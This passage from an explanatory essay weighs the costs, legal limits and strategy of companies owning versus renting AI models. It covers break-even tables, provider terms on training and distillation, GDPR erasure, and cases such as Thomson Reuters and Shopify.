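| Two changes of base model | 1 |
| Initial development ($6 million spread over three years) | 2 |
| Total | 8 |

Suppose also that running the model costs 20 percent of what the company would pay to rent one for the same traffic. If the rental bill is *R* million dollars a year, owning costs 8 + 0.2*R* million. Owning and renting cost the same when *R* is 10. A company with a $5 million rental bill would spend $4 million more a year by owning, while one with a $20 million bill would save $8 million.

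The fixed costs matter more here than the cost of running the model. Shopify's estimate implies that its own model costs about 4 percent as much to run as a frontier model, but using that figure would lower the break-even point only from $10 million to $8.3 million. If the company needed twice as many engineers, the break-even point would rise to $15 million.

Falling rental prices can reverse the result. The next table covers three years for the company with the $20 million bill. Halving each year is close to Zhu's estimate for quality-adjusted prices, and a 13-fold fall is Roodman and Bye's estimate for the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score.

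| What changes each year | Three years of renting | Three years of owning | Saved by owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 million | $36 million | $24 million |
| Rental price halves | $35 million | $36 million | −$1 million |
| Rental price and owner's serving cost both halve | $35 million | $31 million | $4 million |
| Both fall 13-fold | $21.7 million | $28.3 million | −$6.7 million |
| Both halve, but use doubles | $60 million | $36 million | $24 million |

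Cheaper chips and smaller models also reduce the owner's serving costs, but not what it pays its staff. Owning therefore saves the most when use grows at least as fast as prices fall. A small difference in quality could matter more than the difference in cost. In the third row, the company saves $4 million in three years. If the product earns $100 million a year and a slightly worse model loses the company 1.4 percent of that revenue over those years, the loss would exceed the saving.

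An owned model also has to be compared with the cheapest rented model that can do the job. Much of the saving in examples like Shopify's comes from using a smaller model, which a company can also rent.

For Thomson Reuters, lower running costs alone would take a long time to repay the investment. Under the same 20 percent assumption, the company would have to replace about $17 million of rental a year to recover $40 million in three years, before paying for further staff and training. Yet its model, Thomson, handles only 5 to 10 percent of the AI work in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, according to Lorica. The company plans to use the model much more widely and expects other benefits from owning it.

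Cheaper training does not necessarily make the companies that use it more profitable. Qian and colleagues analyse a theoretical market in which two competing companies fine-tune a provider's model. When computing gets cheaper, the provider and consumers gain, but the two companies may earn less, possibly because both can afford to build better products and so must compete harder on quality.

### The right to learn from users

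Even if a company holds the weights, its right to train on what its customers type depends on the law and on what those customers have agreed to.

AI providers can usually train on consumers' chats by default, but not on business customers' data. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out. Even if they do, it may use feedback they submit and conversations it has flagged for safety review. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it to train on business customers' requests and the model's answers. OpenAI's business agreement also forbids this unless the customer explicitly agrees, and a later copy on ConductAtlas contains the same clause. A provider can therefore learn much more freely from people who use its own chatbot than from people who use its model through another company's product.

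The standard business terms bar the provider from training on what its customers share, which weakens a popular argument for owning the model. According to Sequoia, Satya Nadella has argued that a frontier lab's customers give it their knowledge as well as their money.

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, however, a customer can choose to share its data for training. Anthropic may also keep requests and answers for safety reviews when a customer uses models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it promised the customer not to store them. Both providers may freely use any feedback a business sends them about their services, so a company that forwards its users' complaints may be giving away useful information.

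An owner needs similar permission from its customers. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for training on personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's interests do not override. A contract may be stricter than the law. For example, a law firm might let an assistant read its clients' documents but forbid the assistant's maker from training on them. The maker could then own the weights but have no feedback loop from its most valuable customers.

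### Using a rented model's answers

A company that trains its own model often wants a stronger model to repair answers or write examples, but the providers of stronger models limit this. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to train competing AI models. OpenAI forbids using its models' answers to develop models that compete with its products, with two exceptions. Customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and they may build models that mainly sort or classify data if they do not distribute or sell those classification models.

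A private model that sorts complaints by topic would probably qualify for the second exception. A chat assistant trained on OpenAI's answers would not, so the company would have to decide whether its assistant competes with OpenAI's products. This is hard to judge because OpenAI sells general assistants that can help with almost any task. Thomson Reuters reduced the risk by using open-weight models as judges and avoiding large-scale distillation.

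Open-weight models have conditions too. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, which Cisco used for its security model, requires a company to ask for separate permission if it already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The small version of Thomson is for academic and non-commercial use only, so a competitor can download it but not build a product on it. Terms can also change from one version to the next. The Next Web reports that Alibaba wants to start charging the biggest users of its models.

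Companies that rent a model get some legal protection that owners usually lack. Anthropic promises to defend paying business customers against claims that its models' answers, or the data it trained them on, infringe someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* offer similar protection for answers, unless the customer has modified them or ignored safety features. A company that downloads an open-weight model normally has to bear this risk itself or insure against it.

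### Deleting what a model has learned

Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people in the European Union can ask a company to erase their personal data, for example after they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. A company can easily delete a conversation from a log, but training on that conversation may have slightly changed billions of the model's weights. How far the right to erasure extends to those weights depends partly on whether someone could extract the personal data from them.

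The surest way to remove a conversation's influence from a model is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model learned from it and repeat the later training without it. This is easier for a company that starts each version from the same base model, as Meta does, because it can leave the conversation out when it trains the next version. A company that updates the same weights every five hours would have to repeat about 144 cycles to remove a conversation from a month ago. A company that rents its model and stores its lessons as searchable text can delete the entry.

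Regulators could order an owner that trains on data without permission to delete the model as well as the data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after accusing it of misleading users. An owner can limit the damage by recording which data went into each checkpoint and keeping older checkpoints to return to.

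### The cases for owning and renting

The best argument for owning the model is that the fastest feedback loops require access to its weights. A company that rents its model could not run a two-hour cycle like Cursor Tab's, and OpenAI's customers will soon be unable to start even an ordinary fine-tuning job themselves. An owner can also decide when its model changes, which matters if it has to test every version. Owners also depend less on a provider that may become a competitor, as Sequoia warns.

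Owning a model makes the most economic sense when a narrow task gets heavy use and plenty of feedback, and depends on knowledge that public data lacks. Thomson's first task for its own model, reviewing large sets of contracts, fits most of this description. A company that owns one model can also rent others, and The Next Web reports that Thomson's CoCounsel still relies mostly on Claude.

Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, compares renting a model to renting a house, where "you're not building any equity that compounds". The comparison is only partly right, because an owner loses most of its investment in the old weights when the base model changes. Its records, tests and training methods last longer, but a renter can own the records and tests too. Competitors can build the same kind of equity. The legal AI company Harvey launched a model based on Kimi K3 the day before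 Thomson Reuters released its model, Thomson, and Sequoia says Harvey has done much of its research with a team of seven.

One argument for renting is that frontier models keep improving without any effort from the customer. A renter can switch to a better one after a few days or weeks of testing. It doesn't have to worry that its own training will make the model flatter users or forget skills, or that its reward is badly calibrated, and its engineers can spend their time on the product. Sequoia admits that fine-tuning an open model used to be a "treadmill", because the next frontier release could erase months of gains. It argues that open models are now close enough to the frontier to change this. But Thomson's narrow lead over an open model it hadn't trained suggests that new releases can still erase such gains.

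Almost everyone who gives advice on this question has a financial interest in the answer. Sequoia invests in companies that build their own models, and its guide draws on talks by firms that sell training tools. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money when companies rent their models. In *Rent the frontier model, own the one trained on your work*, Neely (2026) reports that the investor Matt Turck recommends renting frontier models for general work and owning smaller ones for a company's own tasks. Neely adds that such an owned model "compounds in value with use" but gives no measurements, and concedes that most people who know how to train one work at a handful of labs.

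A company that is unsure whether to own a model can start by renting one while it collects feedback with its users' permission and builds good tests. The feedback and tests will be useful whichever model it uses later. If changes to prompts and tools stop bringing improvements, it can fine-tune a small open model on part of the work and compare it with the best rented system, giving both the same documents and tools. If the trained model isn't clearly better, faster or cheaper, the company has paid for one experiment rather than a permanent training team.
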